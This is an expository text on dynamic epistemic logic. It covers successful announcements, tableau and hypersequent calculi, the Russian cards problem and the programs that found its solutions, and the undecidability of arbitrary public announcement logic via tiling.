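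### Truths that survive their own announcement

Some sentences are unsuccessful, meaning that announcing them can make them false. For one agent, Holliday and Icard proved that every such failure comes from a sentence like "Bill got his job and Anne does not know it", though the resemblance is often hard to see.

The normal form shows why. Deleting worlds does not change plain facts or make an agent lose knowledge of them, so the only parts that can become false are those of the form "the agent considers r possible". For example, "p is true and you consider q possible" becomes false when announced to a listener who already knows that p and q are not both true, because learning p rules out q. If the speaker adds "and you consider it possible that both are true", the sentence stays true, because a world where both are true survives the announcement.

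One of their disguised examples is "either p and q are both false, or p is true and you either know p or consider q possible". Suppose the listener considers three worlds possible, *only p*, *only q* and *neither*, and the actual world is *only p*. The sentence is true there, because the listener considers q possible, and it is also true in *neither*. It is false in *only q*, so the announcement deletes that world. The listener then no longer considers q possible and still doesn't know p, because *neither* is still possible, so the sentence has become false.

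Holliday and Icard turn this analysis into the one-agent rule mentioned earlier. Deciding whether a sentence is successful is coNP-complete for one agent and PSPACE-complete for several. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof. Here that proof is a small epistemic model where the sentence fails.

With several agents, a sentence entirely about knowledge can fail even though it does not have Moore's form, as Anne's "I know that Bill does not know whether I got my job" did earlier. With one agent, such a sentence is always successful. It is true either throughout the agent's group or nowhere in it, so announcing it truthfully deletes nothing from the group.

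*Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, from November 2026, gives a sufficient condition for a formula to be successful, whatever the number of agents. A formula built only from facts, negated facts, "and", "or" and "knows" remains true after every truthful announcement, including its own. "Anne knows that Bill knows p" is one example. Some successful formulas do not meet the condition, such as "Anne considers p possible" when Anne is the only agent.

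The same paper shows that a formula is successful exactly when announcing it twice has the same effect as announcing it once. For other formulas, a third or fourth announcement may still delete worlds. With one agent and k facts, repeated announcements can delete worlds for at most 2^k rounds. Worlds in the agent's group that agree on the k facts always survive or disappear together, so each round that changes the group eliminates at least one of the 2^k combinations of truth values.

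With two agents and one fact, there is no limit to the number of non-equivalent formulas. The proof arranges worlds in a tree, where a world numbered n has one child for each number from 0 to n−1. At each level, one agent cannot tell a parent and its children apart, and this agent alternates between Anne and Bill from level to level. The fact p is true on every second level, which lets a formula distinguish a parent from its children. One fixed formula is true in exactly those worlds that have a childless child. Announcing it once deletes the worlds numbered 0, announcing it again deletes those numbered 1, and a tree whose root is numbered n is gone after n+1 announcements. Any series of announcements is equivalent to a single one, so these repeated announcements correspond to an infinite list of formulas, no two of them equivalent.

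### Programs and calculi that find the proofs

A program can decide PAL, but this does not provide a good way to find proofs. The reduction axioms come with the rule "from A and 'if A then B', infer B". To prove B by working backwards, a program would have to guess A, which could be any formula.

Tableau methods avoid the guess by trying to build an epistemic model in which the formula is true. They break the formula into its parts, add worlds as needed and abandon any attempt that leads to a contradiction. If every attempt fails, the formula is unsatisfiable. *A tableau method for public announcement logics* (preliminary version 2007), by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, gives such a method for several agents. It uses polynomial space, which is the best possible for a PSPACE-complete problem.

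Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi's 2025 system keeps track of what announcements do without rewriting them away. Their dynamic hypersequents are in effect a table with a row for each world and a column for the epistemic model after each list of announcements. An empty cell means that the announcement deleted the world. To prove that Anne always knows p after a truthful announcement of p, suppose she does not:

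1. Some world must then survive the announcement and have p false in the "after p" column.
2. Because it survived, p must be true in its "before" column.
3. Because announcements do not change plain facts, p must be false in its "before" column too, which is a contradiction.

Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi prove that this system never needs a guessed intermediate formula, a property called cut-elimination. Lerouvillois and Straßburger reduce the bookkeeping further. In their deep-inference system, published in November 2026, a rule can apply anywhere inside a formula, so the proof does not need the table, and each large step of the earlier system breaks into smaller ones. They show that this system does not need guessed formulas either. Both systems cover only one agent. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi expect theirs to extend naturally to several agents, since similar systems exist for epistemic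 logic with several agents, but they leave this to future work.

LogiKEy, a method for encoding many logics in one system, already handles several agents with general-purpose tools. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes how it encodes PAL in the proof checker Isabelle. The encoding defines a PAL formula as a function that takes a world and the set of worlds currently in play, and returns true or false. An announcement replaces that set with a smaller one. Isabelle can then pass questions about PAL to existing automated provers, and the program Nitpick searches for counterexamples.

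The test case is the three wise men puzzle, which is related to the muddy children. A king puts a white spot on each man's forehead and tells them that at least one spot is white. He asks them in turn whether they know their own colour. The first two say no, and the third then knows that his spot is white. The encoding assumes it is common knowledge that at least one spot is white and that each man sees the others' spots, and it states the third man's conclusion as a single theorem. The automated provers find a proof, which covers every epistemic model that meets the assumptions, while a run of a model checker would cover only the one the puzzle suggests. But Isabelle's underlying logic is far more expressive than PAL, and no program can settle every question in it, so a prover that finds no proof may have run out of time.

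### Announcements that follow a pattern

In PAL, a formula has to spell out each announcement, but public observation logic allows patterns that describe sequences of any length. Every world has a regular expression that describes the sequences of events agents expect to observe there, where a star means "any number of times, including none". When something happens in public, the worlds whose patterns do not allow it disappear.

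Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Reasoning about Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete*, use the example of a drone near the border between two territories. In its own territory it expects to see sequences matching (spruce\* pine\* cedar fir\*)\*, and across the border, sequences matching (spruce\* pine\* larch fir\*)\*. After any number of spruces followed by any number of pines, it still doesn't know where it is. If it then sees a cedar, it knows it is in its own territory, and if it sees a larch, it knows it has crossed the border.

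Ghosh and colleagues show that satisfiability for this logic is decidable but 2EXPTIME-complete. Every correct program takes doubly exponential time on some inputs, which grows roughly like 2^(2^n) for inputs of length n. This is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. As in epistemic logic, a satisfiable formula always has an epistemic model with at most exponentially many worlds. This bound is not enough to decide satisfiability, because the regular expression attached to each world could be arbitrarily long. The proof therefore replaces the expressions with explicit steps from one observation to the next and translates the problem into a logic of programs. The translation can make the formula exponentially longer, and deciding the result can take exponential time again.

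The drone's observations are simple events, like announcements of plain facts. But if the repeated announcements can be about what agents know, as in "keep announcing that nobody knows until somebody does", satisfiability is undecidable.

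## The Russian cards: finding an announcement that informs one player and not another

Anne, Bill and Cath draw cards from a pack of seven, numbered 0 to 6. Anne and Bill take three each, Cath takes the last one, and nobody sees anyone else's cards. Anne and Bill want to learn each other's hands, but Cath hears everything they say. She must not find out who holds any card except her own.

The puzzle appeared at the Moscow Mathematics Olympiad in 2000, and van Ditmarsch named it in *The Russian cards problem* (2003). Hagland notes in *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem* that the mathematician Thomas Kirkman had posed it in 1847. It interests cryptographers because Cath, the eavesdropper, learns nothing she can use from a good solution, even though she can reason perfectly and for as long as she likes. Most encryption relies instead on the eavesdropper being unable to do some enormous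 calculation.

A program starts with an epistemic model of all 140 possible deals, since there are 35 ways to choose Anne's hand and then 4 ways to choose Cath's card. A player cannot tell apart deals that give them the same hand. Suppose that Anne holds 0, 1 and 2, Bill holds 3, 4 and 5, and Cath holds 6, written 012.345.6. Anne and Bill then each consider 4 deals possible, and Cath considers 20. The program still has to find the announcement.

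### Safe, but not known to be safe

If an outsider who can see every hand says "Anne or Bill holds 012", Bill learns Anne's hand, but Cath cannot tell whether Anne holds 012 and Bill 345 or the other way round. If Anne says it, Cath learns Anne's hand too, because Anne has not seen Bill's cards and can know that the sentence is true only if she holds 012 herself.

Anne could say "I don't hold 6". Bill could then work out Anne's hand, and Cath would learn nothing because she holds 6. But Anne does not know that Cath holds 6. If Cath held 5, she would learn from the same announcement that Bill has 6, so Anne would be relying on luck.

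A better attempt is "I hold 012 or none of 0, 1 and 2". Anne knows this is true, and everyone learns from it that her hand is 012, 345, 346, 356 or 456. Bill can rule out all of these except 012. Cath can rule out only the three that contain her 6, which leaves 012 and 345. If Anne had 345, Bill would have 012, so Cath cannot tell who holds any of the other cards.

Let *ignorant* stand for "Cath does not know who holds any card but her own". After Anne's announcement, three formulas come out like this in the actual deal:

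| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *ignorant* | yes | Cath cannot tell 012.345.6 from 345.012.6 |
| K_a *ignorant* | yes | Whether Cath holds 3, 4, 5 or 6, she is left with 012 and one hand that shares no card with it |
| K_c K_a *ignorant* | no | Cath considers 345.012.6 possible. There, Anne could not rule out 345.126.0, where Cath would know that Bill holds 1 and 2 |

The plan fails in the last row. Cath knows that Anne only makes announcements she knows are safe. If Anne held 345, she could not have known her announcement was safe, because Cath might have held 0, 1 or 2. Cath therefore rules out 345 and learns the entire deal.

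In PAL terms, Anne's remark comes with a second announcement, K_a *ignorant*, which everyone can infer from her caution. This second announcement is true only in the four deals where she holds 012. Like Moore's sentence, it becomes false as soon as it is announced.

As a remedy, van Ditmarsch (2002), in *Keeping secrets with public communication*, proposes requiring that Cath's ignorance be common knowledge after every announcement. An announcement that meets this condition is called safe. Cath then learns nothing by reasoning about Anne's caution, because *ignorant* is already true in every remaining deal that anyone could have in mind.

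It must also be common knowledge between Anne and Bill that they have reached the goal of knowing each other's cards. Suppose that Bill answers the failed announcement with "I hold 345 or none of 3, 4 and 5", and that Cath has not yet thought about anyone's caution. Anne and Bill now know each other's hands, and Cath still doesn't know who holds any card but her own. But if Anne adds "I know Bill's hand", Cath learns everything, because with 345 in her own hand, Anne would still have been unsure of Bill's.

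### A list of five hands

The following exchange works:

1. Anne says "My hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246."
2. Bill says "Cath holds 6."

Bill can always identify Anne's hand from such a list. He can rule out any hand that contains one of his own cards, which leaves only hands drawn from the four cards he doesn't hold. Any two different three-card hands drawn from those four cards share two cards, but no two hands on Anne's list share more than one, so only one hand can remain.

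For Cath, the program has to go through all seven cards she might hold:

| Cath's card | Hands she cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

In every row, each card that Cath does not hold is in at least one of the hands and missing from at least one, so she cannot tell whether Anne or Bill has it. Since this is true in all 20 remaining deals, it is common knowledge. Bill's answer leaves three deals, 012.345.6, 034.125.6 and 135.024.6, and the same check succeeds for them.

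Anne cannot leave a hand out of her announcement. *The case of the hidden hand* (van Ditmarsch, 2004) considers what happens without 246. If Cath held 0, only 135 would be left and she would know Anne's cards. Anne therefore could not safely make this announcement if she held 135, so Cath can rule that hand out. The other three hands, 012, 034 and 056, all contain 0, so Cath learns that Anne has 0.

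In the olympiad organisers' prepared solution, Anne announces the remainder when the sum of her cards is divided by 7, which is 3 for 012. All seven cards add up to 21, a multiple of 7. Bill adds Anne's 3 to his own total of 12 and gets 15, so Cath's card must be 6, the only one that brings this to a multiple of 7. Anne's announcement is equivalent to listing five possible hands, since only 012, 046, 136, 145 and 235 have that remainder.

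Anne can also list seven hands: 012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236 and 245. These are the lines of the Fano plane, an arrangement of seven points in which every two points lie on exactly one line. This list hides more from Cath than the five-hand list does. After the five-hand list, she cannot be certain who holds any of the other six cards, but 0 is in two of the three hands she considers possible, so if these are equally likely, Anne probably has it. After the seven-hand list, four hands remain possible (012, 034, 135 and 245), and each of the six cards is in exactly two of them. *A case study in almost-perfect security for unconditionally secure communication* (2015) points out that the usual definition of a solution ignores this difference, because it only rules out Cath being certain.

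### Seventeen billion openings

Before anyone has spoken, Anne knows only her own hand and the rules of the game, so she knows the same things in all four deals where she has that hand. Anything she can announce, including a sentence about what she knows about Bill's knowledge, is therefore equivalent to a list of possible hands. Van Ditmarsch states this result in his 2002 paper and credits it to Ben Handley.

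There are 35 possible hands, and Anne's list must include her own to be honest. She can include or leave out each of the other 34, which gives 2^34 possible openings, or about 17.2 billion. Bill may then reply, and after the five-hand list, for example, he has 2^19 possible replies, about half a million.

The search has to end because each informative announcement deletes at least one deal and never the actual one, so a conversation starting from 140 deals can contain at most 139 informative announcements. Van Ditmarsch's procedure tries every list that Anne or Bill could truthfully announce, discards those after which Cath's ignorance is not common knowledge, and checks whether any of the others reaches the goal. If none does, it repeats these steps on the smaller set of deals left by each remaining announcement.

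APAL can express such searches in general, with ◇φ meaning "some true announcement makes φ true". In the card game, as in the job example, every set of worlds that includes the actual one corresponds to some announcement. In other finite epistemic models, the program first has to merge worlds that no formula can tell apart. With n worlds left, it has up to 2^(n−1) sets to try.

The program can try the sets of worlds one at a time and reuse its memory. Storing one set takes n bits, and the program needs one stored set for each ◇ or □ it is currently working on. So polynomial memory is enough, though the time may be exponential. Ågotnes and colleagues show that model checking is PSPACE-complete for APAL, compared with polynomial time for PAL. A single ◇ is easier than the worst case, because a program can quickly check the right set of worlds once somebody supplies it. The difficulty grows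 when ◇ and □ alternate, as in "some announcement after which, whatever anyone announces next, Cath stays ignorant", because the program has to check each possible first announcement against every possible later one.

The goal must also restrict Anne's opening announcement to what she knows. A plain ◇ covers every true announcement, including "Anne or Bill holds 012", which no player could safely make. Logics of group announcements build in this restriction.

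These results assume that the program has a full list of worlds. For larger packs it would need a short description instead, which makes the search harder. Charrier and Schwarzentruber's *Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Mental Programs* (2015), which gives Russian cards as an example, describes each agent's uncertainty by a small program that generates the worlds the agent considers possible. Model checking is then complete for a class called AEXPpol, which lies between exponential time and exponential memory. It is hard even for a single ◇ in front of an announcement-free formula. In the proof, each world that survives the announcement describes one cell of an exponentially large table recording every step of a computation, so finding the right announcement amounts to filling in the whole table.

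### What programs have checked and found

*Model Checking Russian Cards* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2005) verified the five-hand solution with three programs, DEMO, MCK and MCMAS. DEMO, the forerunner of DEMO-S5, needed all 3,920 pairs of deals that a player cannot tell apart. MCK and MCMAS check knowledge over time, so the researchers had to redescribe the announcements as steps in a process. The MCK input took about a hundred lines, while the MCMAS input ran to thousands and had to be generated automatically. No check took more than a few minutes. MCK could not express a sentence that becomes false because somebody announces it, so it could not reproduce the failure of "012 or none of these" in the form given above.

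The symbolic checker SMCDEL verifies the five-hand solution in less than a second, and it can also search for solutions. There are 1,290 candidates for Anne's opening if the search is limited to lists of five to seven hands in which no two hands share more than one card. SMCDEL takes 1.6 seconds to find the 102 that work, of which 60 have five hands, 36 have six and 6 have seven. The six lists of seven are all Fano planes that include 012, and dropping any one of the other six lines from each gives the 36 lists of six.

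Without that shortcut, the search is much slower. There are 46,376 ways to add four hands to 012, and SMCDEL takes about 160 seconds to test them all and find the same 60 lists. If the program must also find Bill's reply, choosing among the seven sentences of the form "Cath holds card n", there are 324,632 combinations and the search takes around 20 minutes.

Hagland extended a later version of DEMO to generate and test announcements automatically. There are 1,669,536 lists of five, six or seven hands that include 012, and checking the knowledge formulas for each list was very slow. Hagland therefore also used conditions on the hands, such as how many cards they share. A program can test these much faster. Both methods give 102 solutions.

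### Other numbers of cards

In a game of size (a, b, c), Anne, Bill and Cath hold a, b and c cards. Van Ditmarsch's 2002 paper lists (4,2,1) and (4,7,2) among the solvable sizes. The method with remainders extends to many games in which Cath has one card, and arrangements similar to the Fano plane work for many others.

Two announcements are not always enough. Let a and c be the number of cards Anne and Cath hold. For Bill to identify Anne's hand whatever he holds, any two hands on her list must share fewer than a−c cards. If c is a−1 or more, the hands on the list cannot share any cards. If Cath then holds some but not all of the cards in a listed hand, she knows that Anne does not have that hand. The remaining cards appear in no other hand on the list, so Cath learns that Bill has them. No two-announcement solution therefore exists for these sizes.

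Some deals that can be solved need more than two announcements, contrary to what van Ditmarsch conjectured in 2002. Ågotnes and colleagues note that for some deals there is a proof that two cannot work, and the 2015 case study mentions a solution with three for (4,4,2). *A colouring protocol for the generalized Russian cards problem* (2012) gave the first solution in which Cath has more cards than Anne. It takes four announcements, and Bill's hand must be very large, growing roughly with the square of Cath's.

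*A geometric protocol for cryptography with cards* (2013) solved many more sizes, but noted that nobody knew exactly which sizes have a solution. *A Distributed Computing Perspective of Unconditionally Secure Information Transmission* (2020) also considers weaker goals, where Bill may need to learn only a little, and allows some cards to stay undealt. If only one card is outside Anne's and Bill's hands, Anne can let Bill learn one of her cards without knowing which one he learned.

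### A longer conversation with seven cards

For the original seven cards, the open question was whether a solution could need more than two announcements. A natural way to look for such a solution is to let two hands on Anne's list share two cards, so that Bill may be unable to tell them apart. In a 2004 paper, Van Ditmarsch examined the list 012, 034, 056, 135, 245, 246. If Bill holds 013, he cannot tell 245 from 246. Van Ditmarsch went through the possible replies and showed that no safe conversation can succeed in that case.

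If Anne and Bill only start conversations that are sure to succeed, Cath can rule out 245 and 246. That leaves the four-hand list from earlier, which is unsafe. The 2004 paper concluded that the longer list was in effect the same as the five-hand solution, and van Ditmarsch corrected this in 2005. Hagland cites this mistake, made while checking by hand, as one reason to use software.

Hagland's program found a list that does work: 012, 025, 034, 056, 135, 146 and 236. Bill cannot tell 012 from 025 if he has 346, and cannot tell 025 from 056 if he has 134. Suppose the deal is 012.346.5:

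1. Anne announces the seven hands. Bill is left with 012 and 025.
2. Bill says "Cath holds 1 or 5". Anne has 1 herself, so she knows that Cath has 5 and that Bill has 346.
3. Anne says "My hand is one of 012, 034, 056 and 236." This rules out 025, so Bill knows that she has 012.

Cath still considers 012, 034 and 236 possible, so she cannot tell who holds any of the other cards. Hagland found a similar ending for each of the other three deals where Bill is unsure, so Cath cannot rule out any hand by reasoning that the conversation would get stuck. *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem* (2021), the conference paper with the same title as the thesis, presents this as the answer to the long-standing question.

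In the longer solution, Cath also does not know when Anne and Bill have finished. If the deal is 146.023.5, Bill knows Anne's hand as soon as she reads out the list. When he says "Cath holds 1 or 5", Anne knows his hand too, so they finish after two announcements. But Cath cannot tell this deal from 012.346.5, where Anne still has to speak again.

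## Arbitrary announcements: why no program decides what can be learned

In the Russian cards problem, a program can try every possible deletion because it knows the deal. Without a known deal, it has no starting point for that search, and the question becomes whether there is any situation in which some announcement has a given effect. Logicians came to this question through a puzzle in philosophy.

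### Which truths can become known

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that if there is even one unknown truth, there is also an unknowable one. Suppose p is true and nobody knows it. Then "p is true and nobody knows it" is also true, and, like Moore's sentence, it can never be known. So anyone who believes that every truth can be known must accept that every truth is already known.

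In *‘Knowable’ as ‘known after an announcement’*, Balbiani, Baltag and colleagues (2008) ask which truths can become known. Following a suggestion by Johan van Benthem, they take "knowable" to mean "known after some announcement". In their logic, APAL, ◇φ means that φ holds after some true announcement, and □φ means that φ holds after every true announcement. A formula φ is knowable for Anne if φ → ◇K_a φ is true in every world of every epistemic model.

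| Sentence | Knowable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| p | yes | Announce p |
| Anne does not know p | yes | She already knows that she doesn't, so a trivial announcement is enough |
| p is true and Anne does not know p | no | Knowing it would be contradictory |
| p is true and Anne does not know q | no | It fails where p and q are true in exactly the same worlds, since learning p then teaches her q |

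Every successful formula is knowable, because agents come to know it when it is announced. Balbiani and colleagues left open whether some rule identifies all the knowable formulas by their form.

Some announcement can always let Anne learn whether p is true. The formula ◇(K_a p or K_a ¬p) holds in every world of every epistemic model, since somebody can announce p where it is true and ¬p where it is false. But no single announcement works in every world, because it would have to be true in all of them and would then tell Anne nothing.

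The same holds for any formula φ. If we announce whether each fact mentioned in φ is true, the remaining worlds agree on all these facts. φ is then either true in all of them or false in all of them, and no further announcement can change that. Anne now knows whether φ is true, though the announcement may have changed its truth value. Moore's sentence, for example, ends up false.

### What counts as an announcement

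The formula ◇φ means that φ holds after the announcement of some epistemic formula that is true in the actual world, and □φ means that φ holds after the announcement of every such formula. Allowing sequences of announcements, or announcements of PAL formulas, would not change these meanings, because the reduction axioms reduce each to the announcement of a single epistemic formula.

The definition leaves out announcements that contain ◇ or □. Including them would make it circular, since evaluating □φ would require checking what happens after the announcement of □φ. *Fully Arbitrary Public Announcements*, by van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kuijer, shows that this circularity is a real problem. Its example has three pairs of worlds that look exactly alike, and a goal ξ that can be reached only in the middle pair, by deleting one world from each outer pair.

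- If ◇ξ counts as false everywhere, nothing distinguishes the three pairs. No announcement can then treat them differently, so ◇ξ is indeed false.
- If ◇ξ counts as true in the middle pair, it distinguishes that pair from the others. A speaker can use it to build the announcement that reaches ξ, so ◇ξ is indeed true.

The circular definition does not settle which answer is right, because both are consistent, as they are for the sentence "this sentence is true". Restricting announcements to epistemic formulas does settle it, but ◇ then does not cover every announcement. Kuijer (2014) showed in *How Arbitrary Are Arbitrary Public Announcements?* that for some formulas φ, □φ is true even though φ fails after the announcement of a sentence that contains □.

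□ could instead range over all sets of worlds that include the actual one. Balbiani and colleagues reject this because two worlds may agree on every formula, and then no announcement could keep one and delete the other. An infinite epistemic model can also have uncountably many sets of worlds, while there are only countably many formulas, so many sets match no formula. Both the undecidability of APAL and the failure of searches through finite epistemic models depend on such sets.

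### Facts that the formula does not mention

In the job example, with *both* as the actual world, Anne learns q from the announcement "if Anne got her job, Bill got his", but Bill doesn't know that she has learned it. So ◇(K_a q and ¬K_b K_a q) is true. Without Anne's letter, there are only two worlds, one where q is true and one where it is false, and Bill can tell them apart but Anne can't. If a true announcement deletes the world where q is false, Bill knows that Anne knows q. Otherwise it deletes nothing and Anne doesn't learn q. The formula is therefore false.

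The formula mentions only q, and every epistemic formula about q alone has the same truth value in both situations. The difference comes from p. Balbiani and colleagues use such a pair to prove that, with two or more agents, no procedure can rewrite APAL into epistemic logic, as the reduction axioms do for PAL. An equivalent epistemic formula could mention only finitely many facts, and a fact it left out could serve the same purpose as Anne's letter.

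For the same reason, no finite number of trials can establish □φ. Suppose a program has checked that "if Anne knows q, Bill knows that she does" holds after each of a thousand announcements. Another announcement, about a fact that none of the thousand mentions, could still make the sentence false.

### How □ makes worlds match

Let K̂_a φ mean that Anne considers φ possible. Ågotnes and colleagues use the formula □(K̂_b p → K̂_a p) to show how strong □ is. It means that after every announcement, if Bill considers p possible, then so does Anne. Suppose p is false in the actual world, and Bill considers possible a world u where p is true. Suppose also that some formula χ is true in u but false in every p-world that Anne considers possible. Then somebody can announce "if p, then χ", with these effects:

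1. The actual world survives, because p is false there.
2. The world u survives, because χ is true there.
3. Every p-world that Anne considered possible disappears.

Bill now considers p possible and Anne does not, so the □ formula was false. If the formula is true, no such χ exists, and every formula true in u is also true in at least one of Anne's p-worlds.

Which of Anne's worlds this is may depend on the formula. One of them might agree with u on all formulas up to modal depth 10, and another up to depth 1,000, without any of them agreeing with u on every formula. Logicians describe this limited agreement using n-bisimilarity. Two worlds are 0-bisimilar if the same facts are true in them. They are (n+1)-bisimilar if the same facts are true in them and, for every agent, each world the agent considers possible from either one is n-bisimilar to some world the agent considers possible from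 the other.

In the chain of lost emails, for example, all worlds beyond world n are n-bisimilar to one another. Worlds 2 and 3 are 1-bisimilar, since no formula of depth 1 distinguishes them. They are not 2-bisimilar, because K_b K_a p is true in world 3 and false in world 2.

With a finite list of facts, there are only finitely many non-equivalent formulas of depth n. For any world, there is therefore a single formula that is true in exactly the worlds n-bisimilar to it. Using this formula as χ shows that, for every n, one of Anne's p-worlds is n-bisimilar to u. The undecidability proof depends on this result.

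### A question about tiles

The proof starts from a tiling problem that logicians already knew was undecidable. A tile is a square with a colour on each of its four edges. There are finitely many types of tile, with unlimited copies of each, and tiles cannot be rotated. The problem is to decide whether copies can cover a quarter of the plane so that touching edges have the same colour. The quarter-plane starts at a corner and extends endlessly to the right and upwards.

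Suppose type A has a red left edge and a blue right edge, type B has a blue left edge and a red right edge, and all top and bottom edges are green. Rows that alternate between A and B cover the quarter-plane. Type A alone cannot cover it, because two copies cannot sit side by side.

Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no program answers this question correctly for every set of tiles. A program can confirm every "no" by trying larger and larger squares, because tiles that cannot cover the quarter-plane also cannot cover an n-by-n square for some n. But if the tiles can cover the quarter-plane, this search goes on forever, and no other program can confirm every "yes".

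The undecidability proof translates each set of tiles into an APAL formula that is satisfiable exactly when those tiles can cover the quarter-plane. A program that decided satisfiability for APAL could therefore also decide whether any given set of tiles can cover the quarter-plane, which no program can do.

### Building a grid out of ignorance

Ågotnes and colleagues need only two agents. Each square of the grid becomes five worlds, one for each edge and one for the centre:

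```
        up                             up
 left centre right ── edge agent ── left centre right
       down                           down
```

- The square agent cannot tell apart the five worlds of a square.
- The edge agent cannot tell apart the worlds of two touching edges, such as the right edge of one square and the left edge of the next.
- The edge agent also cannot tell any centre from any other centre.

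The square agent considers all four edges of a square possible, so a formula can require their colours to fit one of the available tile types. The edge agent cannot tell two touching edges apart, so it knows the colour only if both edges have the same one. A formula can therefore express the rule that touching edges must match as "the edge agent always knows the colour".

The edge agent cannot tell the centres apart, so a formula can also reach the whole grid. From any world, one step for the square agent leads to a centre, one step for the edge agent leads to any other centre, and another step for the square agent leads to the edges around it. Three nested knowledge operators therefore cover every world. This would otherwise require common knowledge, which APAL cannot express directly.

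To keep track of directions, each centre has one of four suits. The bottom row alternates between ♥ and ♣, the next row alternates between ♠ and ♦, and the pattern repeats:

```
♠ ♦ ♠ ♦
♥ ♣ ♥ ♣
```

Epistemic formulas can express all of these rules, but they cannot make the grid close up. In a grid, a walk one square right, then up, left and down returns to its starting point. But any epistemic formula that is true in a grid is also true in an endlessly branching structure where each walk leads to new squares. The same holds for APAL formulas, so French and van Ditmarsch (2008), who first proved APAL undecidable in *Undecidability for arbitrary public announcement logic*, call the result surprising. No APAL formula can force an exact grid, but a formula with □ can force one that is accurate to any given depth.

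One condition requires, at every ♥ centre, that after every announcement, any walk right, up, left and down along the surviving edges ends in a square that still has a ♥ centre. Suppose that some walk ended in a square with no centre n-bisimilar to the starting one, and let χ be the formula that describes the starting centre up to n-bisimilarity. Announcing "if ♥, then χ" would keep the starting centre, because χ is true there, and the edges, because they have no suit. It would delete every ♥ centre in the final square, which violates the condition. So for every n, the walk must end in a square with a centre that is n-bisimilar to the starting one. In a real grid the condition always holds, because the walk ends in the starting square and a true announcement never deletes the actual world.

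The formula imposes its rules only on squares whose centres the edge agent considers possible from the starting world. Neighbouring squares could lie outside this group and break the rules, so the formula needs another condition. After every announcement, if a ♣ centre survives in the square to the right of a ♥ centre, along with the edges between them, the edge agent must still consider some ♣ centre possible. This condition has the same form as □(K̂_b p → K̂_a p), with a step to the neighbouring square replacing what Bill considers possible. So for every n, the edge agent considers possible some centre that is n-bisimilar to the neighbouring square's centre. Similar conditions cover the other directions and suits.

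### From finite patches to the whole plane

If the formula is true in some world, the proof builds a tiling one square at a time. It starts in the corner, moves to a neighbouring square, and replaces that square's centre with an n-bisimilar copy that the edge agent considers possible and where all the conditions hold in full. It then repeats this step from the copy.

Each copy matches its original only to a limited depth, and crossing a line uses up one level. Moving from one centre to the next crosses three lines. To fit a new square into the gap beside two squares already in place, the proof has to go through three squares, which uses up nine levels. A patch that extends n squares from the corner must therefore start with copies accurate to a depth of about 9n. The □ conditions supply copies for every depth, so the proof can build a patch of any size, and the colours of its squares give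 a correct finite tiling.

These tilings may not fit together, since the patch for n = 100 need not contain the patch for n = 50. But there are infinitely many patches and only finitely many types of tile, so infinitely many patches must have the same type in the corner. Among those patches, infinitely many must also have the same type in the next position. Choosing a tile for each position in this way produces a tiling of the entire quarter-plane.

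Conversely, if the tiles can cover the quarter-plane, the formula is true in an epistemic model built from the tiling, with five worlds for each square. So the formula is satisfiable exactly when a tiling exists.

### Five agents, two agents and one

French and van Ditmarsch's 2008 proof uses five agents and a grid colored like a chessboard, with one world for each square. One agent confuses each black square with the white one above it, and another confuses each white square with the black one above it. Two more agents confuse squares with their right-hand neighbors in the same way, and the fifth cannot tell any squares apart.

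The proof needs two agents for each direction because a single agent who confused every square with the one above it would confuse all the squares in a column with one another. With two agents taking turns, each confuses only pairs of squares. Dividing each square into five worlds removes the need for the extra agents. The pairs of touching edges do not overlap, so one edge agent can cover all of them, and the labels "up", "down", "left" and "right" give the directions.

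No such construction is possible with a single agent. Without a second agent to step to another group of worlds, every world that matters is in one group, and nested knowledge operators collapse to a single level. Arbitrary announcements can also be eliminated. For example, "some announcement makes Anne know p while she still considers q possible" is equivalent to "p is true and Anne considers it possible that p and q are both true", because if any announcement has this effect, announcing p does too. Balbiani and colleagues remove every ◇ from one-agent formulas in this way, which leaves epistemic formulas that a program can decide.

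Satisfiability for APAL is therefore decidable with one agent and undecidable with two or more. Ågotnes and colleagues prove the same for group and coalition announcement logic (GAL and CAL), in which the agents make the announcements themselves. Their 2024 version corrects an error that Yuta Asami found in one of the formulas for GAL. The proof for APAL does not use that formula.

The theorem concerns programs that must handle every formula. It also depends on announcements of unlimited modal depth, since the proof has to match worlds to every depth. French and van Ditmarsch point out that a few facts are enough, because the announcements in the proof need only mention facts that already occur in the formula. Ågotnes and colleagues add that the proof relies only on quantifying over everything the language can express and uses no special property of shared knowledge.

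### Can a program at least confirm the negative answers?

The proof also shows that no program can confirm every satisfiable formula, even if it may run forever on the others. Such a program could also confirm every set of tiles that covers the quarter-plane, which no program can do. The proof does not rule out a program that confirms every unsatisfiable formula. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is valid, meaning true in every world of every epistemic model, so a program could confirm every unsatisfiable formula if it could list all the valid ones.

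French and van Ditmarsch state that this is possible and conclude that the problem is co-RE-complete, meaning it is exactly as hard as the question about tiles. Ågotnes and colleagues repeat the claim. Both rely on an axiomatisation of APAL, a set of axioms and rules that yields all the valid formulas and no others. If a program can apply the rules, it can list the valid formulas one by one.

Balbiani and colleagues had proposed such a system. To prove that φ holds after every announcement, their rule requires only a proof that φ holds after the announcement of a new fact p, which the rest of the formula does not mention. This is like a mathematical proof that begins "let x be any number". Formally, the rule lets us infer ψ → [θ]□φ from ψ → [θ][p]φ.

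But a new fact makes new announcements possible. In the job example, adding Anne's letter changed the truth value of a ◇ formula that does not contain it. If the earlier announcement θ contains □, θ might be true without the new fact and false with it, so the new fact cannot safely stand for an arbitrary announcement. *Quantifying over Boolean announcements* (2017) reports that the system and a lemma behind it are incorrect. *The Undecidability of Arbitrary Arrow Update Logic* (2016) notes that the corresponding systems for APAL and GAL are unsound, meaning they can prove formulas that are not valid.

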